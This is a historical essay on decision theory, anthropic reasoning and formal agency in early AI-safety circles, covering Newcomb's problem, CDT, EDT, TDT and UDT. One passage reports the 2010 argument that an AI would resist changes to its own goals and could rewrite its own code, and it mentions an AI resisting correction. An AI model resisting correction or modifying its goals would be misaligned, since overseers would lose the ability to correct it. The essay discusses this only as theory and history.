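# Decision theory, anthropic reasoning and formal agency as preparation for advanced AI, 1998 to 2014

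## The people, the period and the AI they expected

Between the late 1990s and about 2014, a small group of programmers, philosophers and mathematicians tried to prepare for artificial intelligence far more capable than humans by working on theory. They asked how a program should choose when other agents can predict or copy it, and what an agent should believe when it does not know which of several observers it is. They also tried to describe mathematically an ideal agent, and an agent that can rewrite its own code. Their work drew on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, and on anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer of a certain kind.

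Three people were involved almost from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Wei Dai is a computer engineer who wrote a widely used cryptography library and in 1998 proposed b-money, a digital currency that the Bitcoin white paper later cited. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

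### A mind built by programmers

The picture of AI behind much of this work comes from two long texts by Yudkowsky. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defined a *seed AI* as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Programmers would start with crude subsystems that already worked together as one mind. At first that mind would be too weak to understand its own design, so it would improve small pieces of itself using simple performance measures that the programmers supplied. It would begin to redesign itself in earnest only after it had reached general intelligence and understood how its parts worked together. Each improvement would then make it a better designer.

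Training a large neural network has little in common with this. Yudkowsky blamed AI's past failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence, and he thought enthusiasts had oversold neural networks as that essence. He said the parallel architecture of early networks resembled, at most, that of an earthworm's brain. He granted that engineers could train networks on any problem where small changes improved results steadily enough for the available computing power. But he saw them as standalone tools, which might support a designed mind in its early stages but could not replace it.

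In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term *Friendly AI* for the problem of getting helpful and harmless actions from any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. His default scenario was a single seed AI that very quickly becomes superintelligent and gains, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power.

He described its goals as an explicit structure of *supergoals*, which have value in themselves, and *subgoals*, which have value only because the AI predicts that they lead to something else it values. In his example, the AI rates doing A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A therefore has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the AI learns something that lowers its rating of A to 19, the event's desirability drops at once to 8.35.

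Yudkowsky warned that the neat boxes in his diagrams stood for complexes of memory and experience. He expected the AI to learn much of what counts as friendly, partly by asking its programmers questions, rather than have them type all of human morality into a computer. The programmers had to design the architecture that would make the AI seek such lessons and accept correction.

### Choosing and believing by rule

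With enough computing power, Yudkowsky noted, a mind could do without subgoals and judge each possible action by how far it expected the action to fulfil its supergoals. Economists and philosophers know this ideal as maximising expected utility. The *utility* of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum, over the outcomes it might have, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

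EU(action) = Σ P(outcome if action) × U(outcome)

The probabilities are the agent's *credences*, its degrees of belief. When evidence comes in, a Bayesian agent *updates*: it strikes out the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scales up the rest until they again add to 1. (Where evidence only makes a possibility less likely, the agent multiplies that possibility's credence by the probability of the evidence if it were true, then rescales in the same way.)

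One example is a puzzle that Dai posted to a mailing list in September 1997. An experimenter puts you to sleep and flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, he makes an exact duplicate of you and wakes both of you in identical rooms. If it lands tails, he wakes you without making a copy. When you wake, you cannot tell whether you are the original or a copy. How likely is it that the coin landed heads, and how does your answer change once he tells you that you are not the copy?

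Dai thought two sets of answers might be right. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: copying related probability question*, chose the set marked A below, arguing that waking up gives you no information about how a fair coin fell. Set B gives equal credence to each of the three situations you might be in.

| Situation | A, on waking | A, once told | B, on waking | B, once told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, no copy exists | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
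| Heads, you are the original | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Heads, you are the copy | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The updating works the same way in both. The news rules out the bottom row, and the two remaining numbers increase by the same factor. The only disagreement is about the credences on waking, which the updating rule does not determine.

The disagreement also affects what you should do. Suppose that, after giving you the news, the experimenter offers you a $1 ticket that pays $2.50 if the coin landed heads, and treat dollars as utility. On set A the ticket is worth 1/3 × $2.50, about 83 cents, so you should refuse it. On set B it is worth $1.25, so you should buy it.

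Anyone who means to write a mind by hand has to put some answer to such a puzzle in the code, and the same is true of the rule for choosing actions. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, pointed out that the obvious rule (list the available actions, work out what would happen under each, and return the one with the most expected utility) is "not a full specification". It leaves undefined which actions count as available and what "would happen" means. The problem is clearest for a deterministic program in a deterministic world, which will take exactly one action, so its own code rules out nearly every alternative it evaluates.

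Self-modification makes both gaps look more dangerous. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) imagined an AI that might have to make a million changes to its code in sequence without any of them having catastrophic effects. They saw reason to think the AI would protect its present goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not now want people killed, and an AI should resist changes to its goals in the same way. But they added that the AI must correctly foresee the results of its own changes. It needs credences to foresee those results and a rule of choice to decide which changes to approve. A fault in either would affect every judgement the AI makes about its successor, including whether to repair the fault. They therefore included decision theories that would remain stable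 under self-modification in the research they wanted to start.

They did not necessarily design for the outcomes they thought most probable. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that an engineer planning a bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He likewise told designers to assume a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours, programmers who make basic philosophical mistakes, and no chance to recover from a fatal error in the first version. The assumption of a very fast rise was more than a safety margin, because he also considered it the most likely outcome.

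### Mailing lists, institutes and a blog

Dai's puzzle appeared on the Extropians list, a forum for transhumanists, people who hope to extend human abilities and lifespans through technology. The cryptographer Hal Finney (1997) welcomed Dai as a newcomer and remarked that the list had discussed probability and cloning only a little. Yudkowsky replied the same day. Within two more days Bostrom joined in and observed that the puzzle was close to the Doomsday argument of Brandon Carter and John Leslie, in which one infers a shorter future for humanity from one's own place in the order of human births. Dai (1997) agreed, but saw an advantage in the copying version, where the *reference class*, the set of observers one counts oneself among, is the set of your possible copies. The Doomsday argument also needs a reference class, and nobody knew how to choose it.

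The people in that exchange were discussing how humans would handle probabilities once someone could copy minds, not how to design a machine. In *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, Dai (2012) recalled having "no interest in AI at all" in 1997. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the rule for making choices that Dai proposed in 2009.) *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* slightly qualifies this recollection, since it lists a post by Dai to the same mailing list about the "Singularity", the idea of a runaway acceleration in technology, four days after the puzzle. Still, only two of the ten problems on the 2012 list mention a design for an artificial agent, and the rest are puzzles about choice, probability and the existence of other universes.

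Most of the ideas came from older academic work. Soares and Fallenstein trace the study of decisions from Pascal through the statistician Abraham Wald to the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis. The prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by betraying the other although both would gain from cooperating, came from game theory. The earlier scholars wanted to understand rational people or sound statistics. The newcomers took up their problems because a program that others can copy or inspect might routinely face situations that philosophers had invented as extreme cases.

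In January 1998 Dai opened a second forum, the everything-list, for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, suggested questions such as what credences to hold about which universe one is in, and offered as a starting point Bostrom's paper on the Doomsday argument and papers by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark. Discussion on the list began to shift from questions of belief to questions of design. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, asked readers to imagine an oracle without consciousness, built to answer questions in service of a goal such as social welfare. The oracle could begin by searching all possible worlds for instances of itself considering the same question, without having to settle which class of observers it belongs to.

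A third list, SL4, had its first message in February 2000 and dealt directly with superintelligent AI. The Singularity Institute was founded that July. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose until 2006 was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so it meant to build such an AI as well as study it. Dai also wrote on SL4, and the subject lines resemble a research agenda for the following decade: "supergoal stability" in 2002, "uncertainty in mathematics" in 2005 and "prove your source code" in 2008.

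Bostrom's institute housed research on some of these topics at Oxford from 2005 until the university closed it in April 2024. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky's own research on AI safety had gone more slowly than he wanted, so he turned to teaching the habits of reasoning he thought such research required. He did this from November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and from February 2009 on LessWrong, a community site that grew out of his posts there. LessWrong became the main place for this decision theory work, and Dai published the first version of UDT there in August 2009.

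By then the circles overlapped heavily. Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, reported that Tegmark had just joined the Singularity Institute's advisory board, where Bostrom already sat, and that Schmidhuber had spoken at its annual conference. All three authors from the 1998 invitation now had some tie to the Singularity Institute. Bostrom's institute sponsored LessWrong. The Singularity Institute had invited Dai to a small workshop on decision theory, and many of its people had followed the everything-list for years. The overlap helps explain how quickly ideas moved from one puzzle to another. It also makes agreement among these venues weaker evidence than it might look, since much the same people were reading all of them.

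### Why the period ends around 2014

On 23 December 2014, MIRI released a research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). The agenda turned scattered posts and drafts into a list of named technical problems, with a supporting paper for each area. The label *agent foundations* caught on shortly afterwards. In March 2015, MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) announced a site for work on these problems, and in 2016 MIRI added "Agent Foundations" to the agenda's title to distinguish it from a new agenda on machine learning. According to *Welcome new contributors*, many of the forum's early users came from LessWrong or from a closed email group on decision theory.

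MIRI needed a second agenda because AI had changed in the meantime. In *deep learning*, engineers train neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data. The method's rapid spread can be seen in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep learning system in 2010 or 2011, when the best error rate was 25.8%. In 2012 the only such entry, AlexNet, won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten points better than the runner-up. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that most entrants had switched to deep learning by 2013, and that almost all of the 36 teams in 2014 used networks of the same general kind.

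The 2014 end date is partly a convenience, because image recognition is only one part of AI and theoretical work on all these questions continued after that year. But AlexNet contrasts sharply with the seed AI, because training rather than a programmer set the values of its 60 million parameters.

Yudkowsky's 2001 text had allowed for something of the sort. He listed "self-opaque neural nets" among the assumptions that a careful designer should not rely on, because an AI of that kind would lack the skill to rewrite its own goals or resist correction, which would make the task too easy. The harder conditions he listed to plan for included an AI whose thinking its makers could not read.

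## Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories of choice

The expected utility formula weights each outcome by its probability "if" the agent acts in a certain way, and that "if" has a different meaning in each of the two standard theories of choice. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft from a site of explanatory articles to which Yudkowsky contributed, illustrates the difference with two sentences. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is true, because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is probably false. You judge the first sentence by treating Oswald's innocence as new information and adjusting your beliefs to fit. For the second, you imagine that Oswald didn't shoot, keep everything before that moment the same, and work out what would have followed.

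Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the agent's own action as news. Causal decision theory (CDT) treats it as a change to the world whose effects run only forwards in time. Written out, they rank an action A by these sums:

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

CDT: C(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × U(A and S)

Here S ranges over the states the world might be in. P(S | A) is the agent's credence in S given that it does A, and P(A □→ S) is its credence that S would hold if it were to do A. The CDT formula comes from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and *An argument against some causal decision theories* states it in this form. When A cannot affect S, P(A □→ S) equals P(S), the agent's unconditional credence in S.

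### Two boxes and a predictor

The two sums usually rank actions in the same order. The physicist William Newcomb devised a case where they do not. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969.

You see a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and you can take either both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has examined you and forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. You know all this, and the contents can no longer change.

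| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice people make, and treat dollars as utility. EDT uses p directly:

V(one box) = 1,000,000p

V(two boxes) = 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

EDT recommends taking one box whenever p is above 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance. At 90% accuracy, the expected values are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but EDT still recommends one box at that accuracy, by $600,000 to $401,000. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks that many people would take one box even then.

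CDT needs only your credence q that the million is already there:

C(one box) = 1,000,000q

C(two boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, and p does not enter the calculation. This is the *dominance argument*, that the lower row of the table pays more in every column. Schwarz, in *Posts on: Decision Theory*, gives a version in which an imaginary friend has looked inside the opaque box. She would advise you to take both whatever she saw, so you know what a better-informed adviser would say without asking.

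Each answer has many supporters. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed Nozick's count of the first 148 letters from readers of *Scientific American*. Eighty-nine chose one box, 37 chose both, and the other 22 suggested cheating or rejected the set-up. Professional philosophers lean towards taking both boxes. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both and 31.2% chose one.

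One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they're so smart. The philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, answered that he never had the option of a million, because the predictor had reserved it for people it expected to be irrational. But in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* he conceded that this reply could not persuade a one-boxer. A predictor might announce a million for anyone it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. If you believe the announcement, making the rewarded choice is evidence that you will get the million, so EDT recommends it. The same choice would then be both rational and irrational by EDT, which is impossible. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could openly reward irrationality, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

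Another defender of CDT, James Joyce, imagined a two-boxer named Rachel who admits to envying Irene, a one-boxer. In the passage that Arbital quotes, Rachel wishes she were the type of person for whom the predictor leaves $1 million. She is wishing for Irene's options, and still thinks that anyone facing two boxes should take both. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that once Rachel expects to take both boxes, she expects to leave with $1,000. The only aim her choice serves is to get more than she would have got by taking one box, and the paper denies that this aim could justify it.

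### A gene for chewing gum

EDT would look good if wealth were the only test, but it has trouble with cases in which an action is evidence of something bad without causing it. Nozick gave one in his original essay. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One carried a gene for a fatal disease, and the same gene produces a taste for scholarship. The son would enjoy an academic career, but he becomes a baseball player because that would be evidence that the healthier man is his father. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since nothing the son does can change who his father was.

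Yudkowsky later gave a numerical case of this kind, adapting one by Gibbard and Harper about King Solomon. A study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses much more often than people who don't. A second study finds a gene, CGTA, that makes people prone both to abscesses and to chewing gum, and it reports the death rates separately:

| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% die | 8% die |
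| Don't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum lowers the risk of death whether or not a person has the gene. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of chewers carry the gene and only 10% of non-chewers do. Then about 81% of chewers die, compared with about 20% of non-chewers. An EDT agent who knows only these figures avoids gum, because chewing would be evidence of having the gene. A CDT agent keeps its credence that it has the gene fixed and chews, which lowers its risk of death by 3 to 10 percentage points.

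Defenders of EDT often reply with the *tickle defence*. A gene that makes people chew gum presumably does so by giving them a craving, the "tickle", and you can notice a craving before you act on it. Among people with the same craving, those who chew carry the gene no more often than those who resist. Once you have taken the craving into account, your choice gives no further evidence about whether you carry the gene, so EDT recommends chewing too.

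The defence works only if the gene acts through something you can observe in yourself. If it instead affects how you weigh reasons, you cannot see its influence until you have decided. Neal considers a case in which a lesion that causes cancer also affects how people decide whether to smoke, and a cheap test for the lesion is available. CDT recommends smoking whatever the result, so an agent following it would not pay for the test. An agent following EDT apparently would pay, even though EDT would then also recommend smoking whatever the result, since smoking gives no further evidence of the lesion once the result is known. Neal finds this plainly irrational. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, answers a similar argument by saying that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because the act is a symptom only before it.

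The tickle defence is also a problem for one-boxers, because if you could notice in yourself the trait the predictor relied on, taking both boxes would be the better choice under EDT too.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, another player takes the predictor's place. Suppose each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. If the players are exact copies of one deterministic program and receive identical inputs, they must make the same move, so only the $2 and $1 outcomes are possible. An EDT agent compares those two outcomes and cooperates. A CDT agent assigns some credence c to the other copy cooperating and holds it fixed when comparing its own moves. Cooperating then has an expected value of 2c dollars and defecting 2c + 1, so both copies defect and get $1 each.

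Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the other player serving as a rough simulation of them. Leslie (1991), whose Doomsday argument came up on the Extropians list, thought Lewis had not acknowledged how strong his own points were. Leslie called what an agent achieves through a duplicate *quasi-causation*. For example, in a universe made of two matching halves, you can kill a bird in the other half by throwing a stone at the matching bird in yours, even though no force crosses between the halves.

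The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended the idea from copies to people who reason well. In 1983 magazine columns, reprinted in Hofstadter (1985), he called such people *superrational*. A superrational player in a symmetric game expects every other superrational player to reach the same answer, so picks the answer that is best if everyone gives it. If reasoning leads one of them to cooperate (C), Hofstadter wrote, "it will guide everyone to say C". He described this as a belief that reasoning is universal, with no "mystical kind of causality" behind it. The post *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, which quotes him on this point, presents the idea as the core insight of timeless decision theory.

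The set-up itself links the choices of exact copies, but linking the choices of two strangers requires the fairly strong assumption that good reasoning has a single answer and that both will find it. EDT can recommend cooperation on a much weaker assumption. Neal calculates that, with payoffs like those in Newcomb's problem, it does so if what you know about people like yourself amounts to having seen fewer than a thousand of them, half cooperating and half defecting. Your own cooperation then raises your estimate of the chance that the other player will cooperate by enough for EDT to recommend it. Neal still favours defection between humans, because cooperating does not change what the other person does.

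### A chooser that can rewrite itself

Nobody can predict a person this well, partly because people are so hard to copy. Quantum physics rules out a perfect duplicate, as Neal points out, and nobody can measure or simulate a brain in anything like enough detail. But a program on an ordinary digital computer is easy to copy, and someone who has its code, stored data and inputs can run a duplicate on a faster machine and see the choice before the original makes it.

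Joyce's Rachel cannot change her type, but a program may be able to. Arbital describes a CDT agent that gains the power to rewrite its code at 7am. Suppose it knows that a predictor will scan the code at 8am, fill the boxes, and present them at 9am. It can reason as follows:

1. If it leaves its code alone, it will take both boxes at 9am. The scan will reveal this, and it will get $1,000.
2. If it installs a rule for taking one box, the scan will reveal that instead, and it will get $1,000,000.
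3. The rewrite happens before the scan and helps to cause its result. CDT counts effects of this kind, so the rewrite is worth $999,000.

The agent still chooses actions for their effects, and at 7am it can choose what its later program will do, so it never has to accept EDT. It also does not need to know which puzzle is coming, because it can install a general rule for dealing with anyone who learns about its code after 7am.

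If the scan took place at 6am, the contents of the box are already fixed according to CDT, so a rule for taking one box would forgo $1,000. The agent therefore makes sure that its later self takes both boxes from this predictor. An accurate predictor will have foreseen the rewrite, including the exception, and left the box empty.

| Time of scan | Rule the CDT agent installs at 7am | What it gets | What a lifelong one-boxer gets |
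|---|---|---|---|
| 8am | Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 6am | Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

(The figures assume a predictor that makes no mistakes.)

Researchers call the rewritten program *Son-of-CDT*. It likewise cooperates with a copy made after 7am but defects against one made before, even if the older copy has gone through the same rewrite and now runs identical code. It will always differ from a lifelong one-boxer, because the new program, like the old one, has no reason to one-box when the prediction was complete before 7am.

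An agent that cannot edit its code can still *precommit*, or arrange in advance to make a certain choice later. In Arbital's example, a CDT agent pays $100 for an armed assistant who will shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. Once the predictor has gone, the agent will pay another $100 to send the assistant away if it gets the chance. Economists call such predictable reversals *dynamic inconsistency*, and Arbital counts them against CDT as a standard of rational choice. The objection seemed more serious for an AI, because an AI running CDT would try to replace its own code. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, a post written to explain MIRI's research, predicted that any sufficiently powerful CDT system would soon rewrite itself to use something else.

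Two-boxers can accept everything in the story of the rewrite. Schwarz, who thinks taking two boxes is clearly right, calls it uncontroversial that you should commit to one box if you can do so before the prediction. But on this view, someone who binds their later self turns it into an automaton that carries out a plan and no longer decides anything. Newcomb's problem is about what to do when you still have a choice, and a good earlier plan doesn't settle that. This reply is harder to apply to software, because the installed rule may be a complete way of weighing options, in which case the later program decides as much as the earlier one did. Whether builders could leave an advanced AI to repair its own decision theory is a separate dispute that affects the case for doing this research at all.

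### When each answer might be right

In an analysis dated August 2026, Neal argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. In one example, a town was settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, diet and much else. A predictor with access to records such as church registers or library loans guesses people's choices with 80% accuracy. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. Neal takes both, because if you knew exactly how your upbringing and the predictor's records were connected, taking both would be better by $1,000 whatever the connection was, so it should also be better when you don't know the connection. Ahmed's answer about the test for the lesion would apply here too, so the argument is unlikely to persuade a committed evidentialist.

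Accuracy as high as 99.99%, Neal argues, would require the predictor to simulate your thoughts in detail. If a good enough simulation is conscious, you cannot tell whether you are the real chooser or the simulated one. Give each possibility a credence of one half, and suppose you want the real person to be rich in either case. If you are real, taking one box costs $1,000. If you are simulated, it causes the predictor to put in the million. CDT's advantage for one box is therefore

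½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

Unmodified CDT recommends taking one box here, but only if the simulated chooser cares about the real one. If the simulated chooser cares only about itself, its choice affects nothing it values, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

This is probably the best current argument that CDT can give the intuitive answer, but it does not clearly extend to programs. A predictor might work out what a short program will do by analysing its code without running it, and then there is no simulated chooser that the program could think it might be. Neal sets AI choosers aside, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would contain two conscious beings or one. Setting the credence at one half also assumes an answer to the kind of question that Dai's copying puzzle left open.

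Other work tests CDT against deterministic laws. In a deterministic world, if you had chosen differently, either a law of nature would have failed or the universe would have started out differently, and a choice seems unable to bring about either. Ahmed and the philosopher Adam Elga turned this into a dilemma for CDT. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends the theory, partly by examining how laws of nature act as predictors. The dispute matters for software because a deterministic program's code likewise determines its choices.

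EDT's winnings have not settled the matter in its favour either. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argued that they do not vindicate the theory, because its success does not carry over to other problems. If both boxes are transparent, for example, you can see whether the million is there, so your choice gives you no further evidence about it, and EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning supported taking one box even in this version. They had been considering which commitment would make the predictor likely to put the million in, but neither EDT nor CDT bases its recommendation on that once you can see what the boxes contain.

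## Timeless and updateless decision theory

Those one-boxers asked which way of deciding would have led the predictor to put the million in the box. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are attempts to turn that question into a rule a program could follow. An agent following Yudkowsky's TDT chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it is running, wherever that computation runs. An agent following Dai's UDT picks the response to each possible input that is best according to its *prior*, the credences it held before any input arrived. Both theories recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperating with exact copies of oneself. They differ over whether an agent should pay for something after learning that the payment can no longer bring it about.

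### A node for the computation

TDT builds on the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each node in a diagram stands for an event or a quantity, and arrows run from causes to effects. To find an action's effects, you set its node to a value, delete the arrows into it, and follow the arrows out of it. CDT does this with the agent's physical action.

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) argued that ordinary causal diagrams leave out the connection between two machines doing the same calculation. In its example, one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are about to multiply 678 by 987. You know the full physical state of both machines but have not done the multiplication. Someone you trust says the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of one half. An ordinary diagram would then treat the two displays as independent, so a ticket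 that pays $100 if Mongolia shows the first number and Neptune the second would be worth $25. But you would not pay ten cents for it, because you know both machines will show the same number.

He repaired the diagram by adding a node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. The node represents the ignorance of someone who has not worked out the answer, not a physical effect of numbers on matter. That ignorance links the two displays much as a shared cause would.

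An agent's decision is also the result of a computation. Yudkowsky's example is Andy, a mind that runs on a computer. At 7am an experimenter copies Andy, puts the copy through Newcomb's problem, and places $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. Andy himself chooses at 8am. TDT handles the problem like this:

1. Draw the causal diagram. Andy's state at 7am leads to his own choice and to the copy's choice. The copy's choice determines what is in the opaque box. The contents and Andy's own choice determine how much money he gets.
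2. Add a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, which he does not know yet.
3. Draw an arrow from that node to every place where the computation runs or someone predicts it, which here means to Andy's choice and to the copy's.
4. Keep fixed what Andy knows about how he came to face the choice. Then set the new node to each possible output in turn and follow the arrows.
5. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

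If the node is set to "one box", the copy takes one box too, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If it is set to "both boxes", he gets $1,000. So TDT recommends taking one box.

A CDT agent in Andy's place would imagine changing only the 8am choice. It would then be imagining a world in which Andy and the copy run the same computation and get different results. Yudkowsky objected that Andy can see this is impossible. But TDT agents imagine impossible worlds too, since Andy considers several outputs and his computation can return only one of them. Yudkowsky's answer was that a TDT agent doesn't yet know which of the worlds it imagines are impossible.

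A predictor might find a quick way to work out what Andy will do, without running an exact copy of his computation. The young Gauss, the story goes, used a shortcut to add the numbers from 1 to 100 and got 5,050, the same answer as adding them one by one. For a forecast that is only probably right, Yudkowsky drew an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast and attached a probability to it. This gives the same expected values as EDT. He called this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc", since causal diagrams suit unreliable machinery better than half-understood mathematics.

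### Why the gene is different

TDT and EDT give different advice about chewing gum, which protects against throat abscesses but is evidence of the gene CGTA. Yudkowsky noticed that if everybody followed CDT, they would all start chewing when a study reported this, and chewing would stop being evidence of the gene. To explain why it remains evidence, he supposed that people without the gene run a computation that follows EDT, and so avoid gum, while people with it run a different computation, X, and chew.

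The gene then determines which computation a person runs but does not affect what either computation returns, so the diagram has no arrow from the gene to the output of X. Setting that output to "avoid gum" makes everyone with the gene stop chewing, which raises their death rate from 89% to 99% without changing how many people have the gene. TDT therefore recommends chewing.

In 1969 Nozick asked one-boxers to explain what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from cases like this one, where almost everyone ignores the bad news. TDT's fairly clear answer is that the prediction, unlike the gene, depends on what your computation returns.

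Supporters of CDT need not accept that this is the right way to imagine having chosen differently. Yudkowsky himself wrote an exchange in which a TDT agent tells a CDT agent to try taking one box, just once, and see what happens. The CDT agent proposes another test, in which a force that the predictor did not foresee presses the one-box button for him. He expects the box to be empty, and it would be. Each test comes out as its proposer expects, because the two agents disagree about the results of choices nobody made, which nobody can observe.

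### Worlds as programs

Yudkowsky took some years to write up timeless decision theory (TDT). Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon, and in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) he put together a different theory from ideas discussed on LessWrong. Yudkowsky replied that same month with a summary of TDT, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and admitted that the theory had gaps. For example, he could not say in general how to draw the arrows when one computation reasons about another without simulating it.

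Dai's theory models both the agent and the world as programs and uses no causal diagram. The agent's source code S takes an input X, which contains all the agent's memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world program runs S on X somewhere in its execution. If S returns Y there, every program that runs S on X gets Y. The choice also affects any program that runs a different subroutine that always returns the same output as S.

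The agent may not know which program describes its universe, so its code contains a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on. A run of P1 produces a history E1, a run of P2 a history E2, and a utility function U gives a number to each whole list of histories. The agent then works as follows:

1. It receives the input X.
2. For each possible output Y, it estimates how probable each list of histories would be if S returned Y on X. Call these probabilities P_Y.
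3. It calculates the expected utility of Y:

Σ P_Y(E1, E2, E3, …) × U(E1, E2, E3, …)

4. It returns the Y for which this sum is largest.

The agent does not remove the worlds that X rules out at any of these steps. This usually does not change which Y comes out best, because a world in which S never receives X, and which does not otherwise depend on S's answer, adds the same amount to the sum for every Y.

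Dai checked this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and it scores higher the more accurate it is. The best outputs are the fractions of red balls still in the urn, which are 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball is drawn and 3/8 after two. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would give the same numbers.

### Paying after the coin has landed

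Updating does make a difference in the *counterfactual mugging*, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009. A reliable predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid it $100 if the coin had landed heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega explains all this and asks for $100.

Under both CDT and EDT, you should refuse to pay, since you know that you will not get the $10,000 either way. The same holds under TDT, because in its fourth step the agent keeps fixed what it already knows. Yudkowsky thought paying was right but conceded in 2009 that he had no general theory that produced this answer.

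Dai wrote the problem as a short world-program. The agent starts with $100. On heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, it has Omega predict what S would return on "heads" and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". With an accurate Omega, the balances come out like this:

| Output of S on "heads" | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Average |
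|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

UDT recommends paying even if Omega is not very accurate. A policy of paying costs $50 on average, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

Many people find this hard to accept, because the $5,050 is an average over two cases and you know which one you are in. One argument for paying is that an agent that expected offers like Omega's and could rewrite itself would make itself into one that pays. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, gave a more general argument about *policies*, which are complete lists of what to do on each possible observation. Measured in advance, an agent that chooses among policies does at least as well as one that only ever acts on what it sees. It can choose the policy of acting on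 what it sees if that is best, whereas the other agent cannot always imitate the best policy. However, someone who has seen the coin can still ask why they should measure in advance.

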